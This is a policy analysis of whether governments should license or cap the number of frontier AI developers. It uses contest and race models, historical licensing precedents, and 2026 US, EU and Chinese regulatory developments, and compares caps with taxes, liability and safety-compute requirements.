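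Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around Fable's safeguards. It said the jailbreak had exposed only minor software flaws, which other companies' models could also find. It also argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no frontier company could release a new one. If that is right, no frontier company could qualify for a licence that required its models to have no narrow jailbreaks, even if the number of licences were unlimited.

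The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on these and future models. The department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. The arrangement therefore looks much like a licence with conditions.

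OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 on June 26 with a preview that was limited, at the government's request, to around 20 companies (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that these customers needed government clearance first. OpenAI said only that it had told the government which companies were taking part (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). It agreed to the limits because it thought this was the best way to reach a wider release within weeks, but it didn't want the process to become the long-term default.

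GPT-5.6 went on general release on July 9. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites a source who said the administration had approved the release after further testing. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for Lawfare, Adam Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner, who works at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, made the case at more length in its *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that no single step created a licence, but that a company that had seen what happened to Anthropic could hardly treat the next request as optional. The White House is right that the order requires no permission, but Conner's description seems closer to how the system worked that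 summer. OpenAI delayed its launch at the government's request, two weeks after the government had forced a competitor to withdraw its best models.

Even so, the system licensed only releases. Neither company needed permission to train its next model, and the number of American frontier developers stayed the same. But for almost three weeks, customers couldn't buy Anthropic's two best models, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 remained on sale. Conner worries that a president could use the same power to hold back one company and let a competitor go ahead, perhaps one in which the president's family had invested. A government could choose the contestants this way without announcing a cap. The ban on foreign employees could also have slowed Anthropic's research if it had lasted.

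Secrecy makes this harder to detect. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but didn't publish it. Five Democratic senators had asked how the administration judged a model's risk to national security (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* had called the June action the worst version of a licensing regime because it was arbitrary and came after the model's release.

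An unpublished standard is probably worst for newcomers. OpenAI could send technical experts to Washington to answer the government's questions, but a smaller company might not know whether the rules applied to it. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the hacking tests classified while publishing a computing or capability threshold, so developers can tell whether they face a review.

### The bills before Congress

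Congress has considered several ways of putting these powers into law. A Senate draft in September 2026 would have let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). It would also have given AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills under consideration by December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee the testing of advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. None is known to cap the number of developers.

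The MONITOR Act comes closest to ordinary licensing, since a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Both rely on independent organizations for testing. The July version of the FRONTIER Act licenses these organizations and only requires developers to register, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). If the government licensed too few testers, developers might have to queue, and the testers would probably serve the companies with the most business to offer first.

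Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models even before the companies used them internally. The regulator could also limit how fast a developer's models improve, or the computing power and other resources used to develop them. These limits resemble the common speed limit in Gan's model, which lowered the risk of catastrophe far more than removing a competitor did. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem.

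The FRONTIER Act's sponsors have tried to keep the burden off small companies, and the July version makes a developer's duties depend on its size. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor, said the bill focused on a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Another draft, the Great American AI Act, applies its main duties to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). California's law has used the same figure since January 2026.

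A revenue threshold partly addresses the complaint about incumbents, because the companies that earn the most bear the costs. But a well-funded laboratory could train a frontier model before it had much revenue, and would then escape the rules when a safety regulator might most want to inspect it.

### Europe and China

The EU doesn't require a licence before a company trains or releases a general-purpose model. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of using 10²⁵ operations to train a model, or of learning that it will. It then has to assess and reduce the most serious risks. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

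If the Commission excluded a model, Europeans would have one fewer to choose from, but its developer could keep working and selling elsewhere. For a company that earns most of its money outside Europe, exclusion might not change its research at all.

Since August 2023, China has required providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register before offering them to the public. A technical standard sets out how to test the models. For instance, a model should refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it isn't supposed to answer. Companies that only do research, or that don't serve the Chinese public, don't have to register.

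The Chinese authorities had registered 302 AI services by the end of 2024, 238 of them in that year. One company can register several services, and most of them are far from the frontier, so the total overstates the number of frontier developers. But it shows that a government can require approval before launch and apply strict political controls without ending up with a small field.

### When governments fixed the number

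The US Air Force did fix the number when it set up the competition that Lockheed's F-22 won. Seven companies bid, and in 1986 the Air Force chose Lockheed and Northrop to build and fly prototypes, paying each about $691 million. This limited the number of designs more than the number of companies, because Boeing and General Dynamics, which had both bid, joined Lockheed's team, and McDonnell Douglas joined Northrop's. A cap on AI developers might likewise lead companies without a licence to partner with those that had one.

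The rivalry ended when Lockheed won in 1991. The Air Force had planned to buy 750 aircraft, but the government kept cutting the order as the Cold War ended and costs rose. Lockheed delivered only 187 for service.

The number of possible competitors also fell. General Dynamics sold its fighter business to Lockheed in 1993, and Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997. When the Air Force chose the F-22's successor in 2025, Northrop had declined to bid, which left only Boeing and Lockheed. The fly-off was probably not the main cause, since defence budgets shrank in the 1990s and the Pentagon encouraged mergers. But a sponsor that wants only two contestants today may want more to choose from later, and the firms it turns away may have left the market by then.

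Mobile phone licences are a closer precedent for a cap, because the licensees compete for customers for years. In the early 1980s the US Federal Communications Commission allowed two cellular networks in each local market and reserved one licence for the local telephone company. Parker and Röller (1997), in *Collusive Conduct in Duopolies*, found that prices were higher than if the two licensees had competed independently. The same companies often faced each other in several cities or owned networks together, which gave them reasons not to undercut each other. From the mid-1990s the commission sold licences to new competitors.

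The government had a physical reason to limit these licences, since networks that use the same frequencies interfere with each other. Nothing similar limits the number of companies that can train AI models. A regulator would have to choose the number on other grounds, and would find that number harder to defend if a company met every safety standard and still couldn't get a licence.

A fixed number of licences may not keep the number of competitors fixed. In 2000 the British government sold five licences for third-generation mobile networks and reserved one for a newcomer, which launched the Three network in 2003. Orange and T-Mobile merged their British networks in 2010, and Vodafone and Three merged theirs in 2025, reducing the five networks to three.

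## What the contest results imply for a cap on AI developers

A contest sponsor wants contestants to try hard, but a regulator that capped the number of AI developers might want them to hurry less. Some developers say they want that too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for slower development so that safety research could catch up. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita explained in an article from the University of Chicago's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that companies may favour common rules because these reduce the pressure to cut corners.

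Several economists have modelled the AI race as a contest, but nobody appears to have applied the results of Taylor, Fullerton and McAfee, or Che and Gale to AI licensing. Applying them to a cap on developers is therefore a new inference, and the lottery figures used for it are illustrations rather than forecasts.

### Which kind of effort does the harm

Suppose identical developers compete in a lottery contest for a prize of 100, and effort is whatever they spend on getting ahead quickly. The table shows three ways to measure the harm this might do.

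| Developers | Total effort | Effort of each | Sum of squared efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 25 | 1,250 |
| 3 | 67 | 22 | 1,481 |
| 5 | 80 | 16 | 1,280 |
| 10 | 90 | 9 | 810 |

If every experiment carries the same small risk, harm is proportional to total effort, and the safest number of developers in the table is two. If the harm comes from whichever developer works hardest, perhaps because its staff skip tests to meet a deadline, ten is safest. The last column covers a case in between, where doubling one developer's effort quadruples the harm it does. In that case, harm is greatest with three developers and least with ten.

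By that last measure, the effect of a cap depends on how many developers there were before it. Going from three to two lowers the harm by 16 percent. Going from five to two lowers it by only 2 percent, and going from ten to two raises it by more than half.

More generally, a cap of two developers increases total harm if harm rises steeply enough with each developer's effort. If there would otherwise be ten developers, this happens once doubling a developer's effort triples the harm. With five developers, doubling the effort has to raise the harm slightly more than fourfold, and with three, about elevenfold. So cutting the number from three to two would probably reduce the harm in this contest, while cutting it from ten to two might well increase it.

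Taylor (for long contests) and Che and Gale favoured small fields because each contestant tries harder when it has fewer rivals. A cap could therefore make each remaining developer hurry more, which should concern a regulator that wants the opposite. Total spending may still fall, as it does in the lottery contest, so these results don't settle whether to impose a cap. Fullerton and McAfee chose two firms to save on fixed costs, a reason that has less to do with haste and matters little to a regulator that isn't paying those costs.

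The case for a cap is weaker if the race resembles an all-pay auction, where two developers spend as much in total as ten. If identical developers behave alike, cutting their number from ten to two raises the expected highest effort from 53 to 67 and the expected sum of squared efforts from about 5,300 to 6,700. The cap therefore doesn't help on any of the three measures.

A single developer would be safest on all three, because a contestant with no rival makes no effort in either model. A regulator might therefore welcome the same result that stops a sponsor from admitting only one contestant. But a real monopolist would still have to please customers, and the lone supplier in Che and Gale's auction does the efficient amount of research. A monopoly would also concentrate power in the way Forethought fears.

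### Why race models favour fewer developers

*Racing to the Precipice* seems to match the total-effort column. When nobody knows anyone's capability and µ and e are both 1, the percentage risk of disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model and total effort in the lottery contest are both 100(1 − 1/n) with n teams.

However, individual contestants respond to a larger field in opposite ways. As the field grows from two to ten, each contestant in the lottery cuts its effort from 25 to 9, while each team in the race goes from giving up half of its precautions to giving up nine tenths.

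The lottery and the race differ because haste in the lottery hurts a contestant whether it wins or loses, while a skipped precaution in the race hurts a team only if it wins. When rivals join the lottery, each unit of effort adds less to a contestant's chance of winning, so it cuts back. Extra rivals in the race make each team less likely to win, and so less likely to be hurt by the precautions it skips.

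Gan's model works similarly. Leaving aside the danger, arriving a month earlier raises a lab's expected payoff by 2.5 percent with two labs, 2.75 percent with three and 2.7 percent with four. These gains are almost the same, so additional labs speed up the race mainly because each lab bears a smaller share of the danger. Without that effect, a fourth lab would make the others race slightly less hard, as it would in the lottery.

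The lottery model fits spending on chips and researchers, because a company loses that money if a rival wins. *Racing to the Precipice* better describes a company that releases an AI model without proper testing, since it suffers mainly if the model turns out to be dangerous. A large field might therefore consist of companies that each spend less and take more risks. A regulator worried about the scale of AI research would then reach a different conclusion about a cap than one worried about skipped tests.

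Some experimental evidence suggests that a poor chance of winning encourages risk-taking. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) cites earlier contest experiments in which people often took greater risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took most of the prize. In its own two-player race, players who were behind chose unsafe development more often. A cap would improve the average licensee's chance of winning, which should reduce this risk-taking. But one of two licensees will usually be behind, so a cap of two wouldn't eliminate it.

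### How a cap could change the prize

A sponsor chooses both the prize and the number of contestants. In the AI race, customers and investors decide what winning is worth, and a cap could raise that value. Two companies can probably charge higher prices than five, and investors may put more money into a company that the law protects from new rivals.

In the lottery contest, effort rises in proportion to the prize. A cap that cuts the number of developers from five to two lowers total effort from 80 to 50 if the prize stays at 100. If the prize rises to 160, total effort returns to 80, and each of the two developers exerts 40, compared with 16 when there were five. If the cap cuts the number from three to two, raising the prize by a third cancels the reduction.

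A cap's effect on risk also depends on whether the extra money goes to the winner or to both licensees. In Gan's model, a lab that survives is worth something even if it loses the race, and the winner receives an additional prize worth three times as much. Going from three labs to two lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 53 percent. By Gan's formulas, if the cap also doubled the winner's prize, the probability would be about 61 percent. If it instead doubled what each lab was worth regardless of who won, the probability would be about 41 percent, because both labs would have more to lose in a catastrophe.

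A cap might therefore work better if it gave both licensees steady profits than if it left them fighting for a single dominant position. Customers would pay for those profits through higher prices. The estimates rest on a scenario chosen for illustration, so the ranking of the results is more useful than their exact size.

The licences would also be prizes. Each of two developers in the lottery contest expects a profit of 25, so two licences are worth 50 together, and companies might spend up to that much trying to qualify. If the regulator announced that it would license the two most capable developers, companies could start racing before the cap took effect. Total effort could then reach 100, with 50 before the cap and 50 after it, compared with 80 if five developers had competed without a cap.

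A regulator could turn this to its advantage by giving the licences to the companies with the best safety research. It would then be an ordinary sponsor, with a licence as the prize, and would want contestants to try hard. The arguments for and against a small field would apply with few changes. But the regulator would have to judge whose safety research was best, and unlike a sponsor buying an engine, it couldn't simply see whether the product worked.

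### Charging for licences and choosing who gets them

Fullerton and McAfee's argument for admitting two firms depends on an entry fee. In Fu and Lu's model, the designer adds the fees to the prize to make contestants try harder. A regulator that wanted less effort would have to keep the fees instead of adding them to the prize.

A fixed licence fee wouldn't slow the licensees down. If the regulator charged each of two developers 20, each would still spend 25 on competing, because it would already have paid the fee when it chose its effort. A tax on effort, such as one on the computing power used in AI research, would slow them down. If the tax doubled the cost of each unit of effort, every developer would halve its effort.

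Auctioning the licences could also select the wrong companies. An auction favours the firms that expect to profit most, which usually suits a sponsor because those firms have low costs. But a company can also have low costs because it skips precautions. Suppose two equally skilled companies want the last licence, and precautions make one company's effort 50 percent more expensive than the other's. The careless company would expect a profit of 25 against a licensee with the same costs as its own, while the careful one would expect 16 against that licensee. Fullerton and McAfee's entry auction is designed to choose the company with the higher expected profit, so it would choose the careless one.

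A minimum safety standard would reduce this problem, because every bidder would have to pay for the same basic precautions. But it wouldn't help the regulator pick a company that wanted to do more than the minimum. For that, the regulator would have to assess the applicants itself. It could choose badly, and a limit of two companies would leave little room to correct the mistake.

### Developers outside the licence

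A sponsor can refuse entries from firms it didn't invite, but a national regulator can't stop foreign companies from competing. It also can't recall open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Suppose the lottery contest has five identical developers, three in the United States and two abroad. The table shows what happens if the United States caps the number of its developers.

| American developers | American effort | Foreign effort | Total effort | Chance that a foreign developer wins |
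|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48 | 32 | 80 | 40% |
| 2 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 75 | 50% |
| 1 | 22.2 | 44.4 | 66.7 | 67% |

Closing two American developers would lower total effort by only 17 percent. The foreign developers would try harder because they had fewer rivals, and the chance that one of them wins would rise from 40 to 67 percent. If they were less careful than the American developers, the race could become more dangerous even though total effort fell.

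American AI developers face serious foreign competition. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, unsettled Silicon Valley by approaching the performance of the best American models. The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, argued that compulsory testing would put the United States at a disadvantage because China wouldn't adopt the same rules. Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize".

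*Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* objects more broadly that the cost of training a model with any given capability will probably keep falling as hardware and algorithms improve, until too many organizations can afford it for governments to police. On this view, licensing would delay the risks by a few years at most and would increase the power of large companies in the meantime.

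A few years could still be valuable to someone who thinks safety research needs only a little more time. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* expects American rules alone to provide even less time, but still supports them. It estimates that the US leads China by about four to eight months, and that China would take about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of American ones and use algorithms discovered in America.

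The lottery contest leaves out this kind of learning. If followers copy the leader, slowing the leader slows them too, and the foreign effort in the table overstates how fast they would advance. But a cap would close the third- or fourth-best American developer and leave the best one free to go as fast as it liked. That wouldn't necessarily slow the leader, and Chinese companies could still learn from its latest models. A speed limit on every American developer would do more to slow both countries.

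The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from able to stop a foreign government from stealing their models. If China can steal each new model soon after an American company trains it, racing ahead gives the United States little lead. Slowing down while improving security might even leave the United States further ahead when AI becomes better than people at most tasks.

Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals, but it gives an idea of what happens when a rule binds only some competitors. If one of three labs slows almost to a halt, the other two cut the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, whereas it falls to 6 percent if all three obey the same limit. The unrestrained labs slow down in Gan's model, but the foreign developers in the lottery speed up, so it is uncertain even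 whether developers outside a cap would speed up or slow down.

### Collusion between two licensees

Contestants can often earn more by agreeing not to try hard. Suppose two developers compete in the lottery contest every year. If both spend almost nothing, each can expect a profit of nearly 50 a year instead of 25. A developer that breaks the agreement can make nearly 100 that year by spending a little more than its rival, but then the agreement collapses and both go back to making 25 a year.

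With two developers, keeping the agreement is worthwhile if each values next year's profit at least two thirds as much as the same profit this year. For n developers, the required fraction is n/(n + 1), so it is three quarters for three developers and five sixths for five. A cap therefore makes collusion easier to sustain by limiting the number of developers.

If contestants agreed to do little research, the sponsor would pay the full prize and get almost nothing for it. A regulator that wanted slower AI development might welcome such an agreement among developers. But developers that can agree to slow down can also agree to keep prices high, as America's first mobile phone licensees did when there were only two in each city.

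Collusion is also least likely to hold when a regulator would most want it to. If a company expects to win a permanent lead this year, it has little reason to preserve the agreement for next year. The race to build the first AGI may be much more like a single contest than an annual one.

AI developers can sometimes hold back without an agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that lose all their future profits if either pushes AI so far ahead of safety research that it causes a disaster. When the danger is high enough, holding back is an equilibrium and racing at full speed is not. When the danger is low, the firms race. In between, either pattern can persist, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

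Hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, so a regulator could encourage restraint by requiring developers to disclose what their internal models can do. It could apply this rule to five developers as well as two, although the paper's results cover only two.

Competition law might make it harder for AI developers to agree openly on restraint. On September 29, 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and outside audits. The accord doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, but the companies will meet regularly to set safety standards. Gan notes that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and suggests treating agreements on safety or the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output. If only two companies were licensed, a regulator would have few other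 companies' prices to compare with theirs when checking whether they were coordinating on prices as well as on safety or pace.

### When a licensee fails or a newcomer arrives

A small field is also fragile. Suppose each licensee has a 10 percent chance of failing or losing its licence before the regulator can replace it, and that these events are independent. The chance that fewer than two licensees will remain is 19 percent if the regulator starts with two, and 2.8 percent if it starts with three. Admitting a third company, which a sponsor might leave out to save a fixed cost, would therefore protect quite well against a monopoly.

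A surviving monopolist would have less reason to race, so a regulator concerned only with haste might not mind this failure, though customers should. The government would also gain an awkward kind of power, since suspending one of two licensees would leave the other with the whole market.

The government might not have to suspend anyone. The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI had noticed how the government treated Anthropic for trying to negotiate a contract for AI services on classified systems. OpenAI signed its own contract with the Defense Department the next day. If only two companies held licences, each would know that a dispute with the government could give its rival a monopoly.

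A research tournament ends on a known date and the sponsor can invite different firms next time, but a cap may stay in place while the technology changes. The company with the safest method of building AI five years from now might not exist yet, and under a cap both licences could already be taken when it arrives. It would then have to wait, move abroad or sell its method to a licensee.

The regulator could let newcomers in by making licences expire. But a developer whose licence was about to expire would have a reason to show quick results, especially if the regulator judged applicants by their capabilities. Frequent renewals would therefore give newcomers more chances to enter but also create more races to qualify. Judging applicants by their safety records would avoid some of this, although it would favour incumbents, which have had longer to build a record.

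### What a licence can do without a cap

A regulator can change what developers do without deciding how many there should be. The table compares some options in the lottery contest, starting from five developers. The last row applies to either a tax that takes half the prize or a levy that doubles the cost of effort.

| Rule | Total effort | Effort of each | Sum of squared efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
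| Five developers, no restriction | 80 | 16 | 1,280 |
| Cap of two | 50 | 25 | 1,250 |
| Cap of two, and the prize rises to 160 | 80 | 40 | 3,200 |
| Five developers with a tax or levy | 40 | 8 | 320 |

The tax does better than the cap on every measure because it reduces each developer's effort without removing its rivals. Gan's model gives a similar result. By its formulas, taking two thirds of the winner's prize in a three-lab contest would lower the probability of catastrophe to 49 percent, compared with 53 percent if one lab were removed.

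Taxing the prize reduces risk in some models but not in others. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a tax leaves the risk unchanged if each team cares only about its own success. The tax makes winning less valuable, which gives teams less reason to cut corners, but it also makes a safe success less valuable, which gives them less reason to take precautions. These two effects cancel out. In Gan's model, the tax reduces risk because it doesn't change what labs are worth if they survive and lose the race.

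Sharing the prize with the losers would lower the risk of disaster even in the model from *Racing to the Precipice*. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends that model to include a windfall clause, a promise by developers to share extremely large profits. With two teams and both µ and e equal to 1, making the winner give a quarter of its gain to the loser would lower the risk from 50 to 25 percent, because winning would matter less and each team would have more reason to want its rival to succeed safely.

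Legal liability works more directly, by making a company pay for the harm it causes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many harms from AI fall on outsiders, so companies may have too little reason to prevent them. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, with five teams and the same µ and e, the risk of disaster would fall from 80 to 30 percent if a team that caused one had to pay damages equal to the value of a success.

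Liability is more useful for smaller harms, such as a cyberattack that an AI model helps to carry out, than for global catastrophes. No company could pay for a global catastrophe, and the worst ones would leave no survivors to compensate. A regulator could strengthen liability by requiring developers to hold insurance or deposit money in advance, but the amount would still be tiny compared with the loss from a catastrophe.

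A licence can also set conditions on how developers work. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to spend at least 25 percent of their computing power on safety research and to publish the results. Publication would discourage them from passing off ordinary AI research as safety work, since their competitors would benefit too.

A safety requirement alone might achieve less than it appears to. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing power spent on safety from 5 to 25 percent lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent. The labs respond by increasing capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their computing power, leaving less to serve customers, and this undoes part of the benefit. The AI Futures Project's plan would prevent this by also requiring companies to use 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers, which would leave only 5 percent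 for making models more capable.

The AI Futures Project's other proposals include a rule that companies may use AI in their own research only if they finished training it at least nine months earlier. Eventually the group would like the government to set a maximum level of risk, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month, and have outside assessors judge whether each company stayed below it. Companies could then choose the cheapest way to reduce the danger. But the group warns that a hostile government could abuse these judgments to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder with a fixed limit on computing power.

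Meeting all these conditions would cost money, and some companies would drop out. Sacks also expected long queues for approval. A writer in Fortune replied that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants despite plenty of safety rules. Frontier AI is far more expensive to enter than the restaurant business, so far fewer companies would remain. But any company that could meet the conditions could still compete.

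A cap could be a useful addition if the regulator had too few qualified auditors to watch every developer. The AI Futures Project wants auditors to have the same access as employees, and a government might be able to arrange that at three companies sooner than at ten. The regulator would then base a temporary cap on the number of auditors, and could raise it as it trained more.
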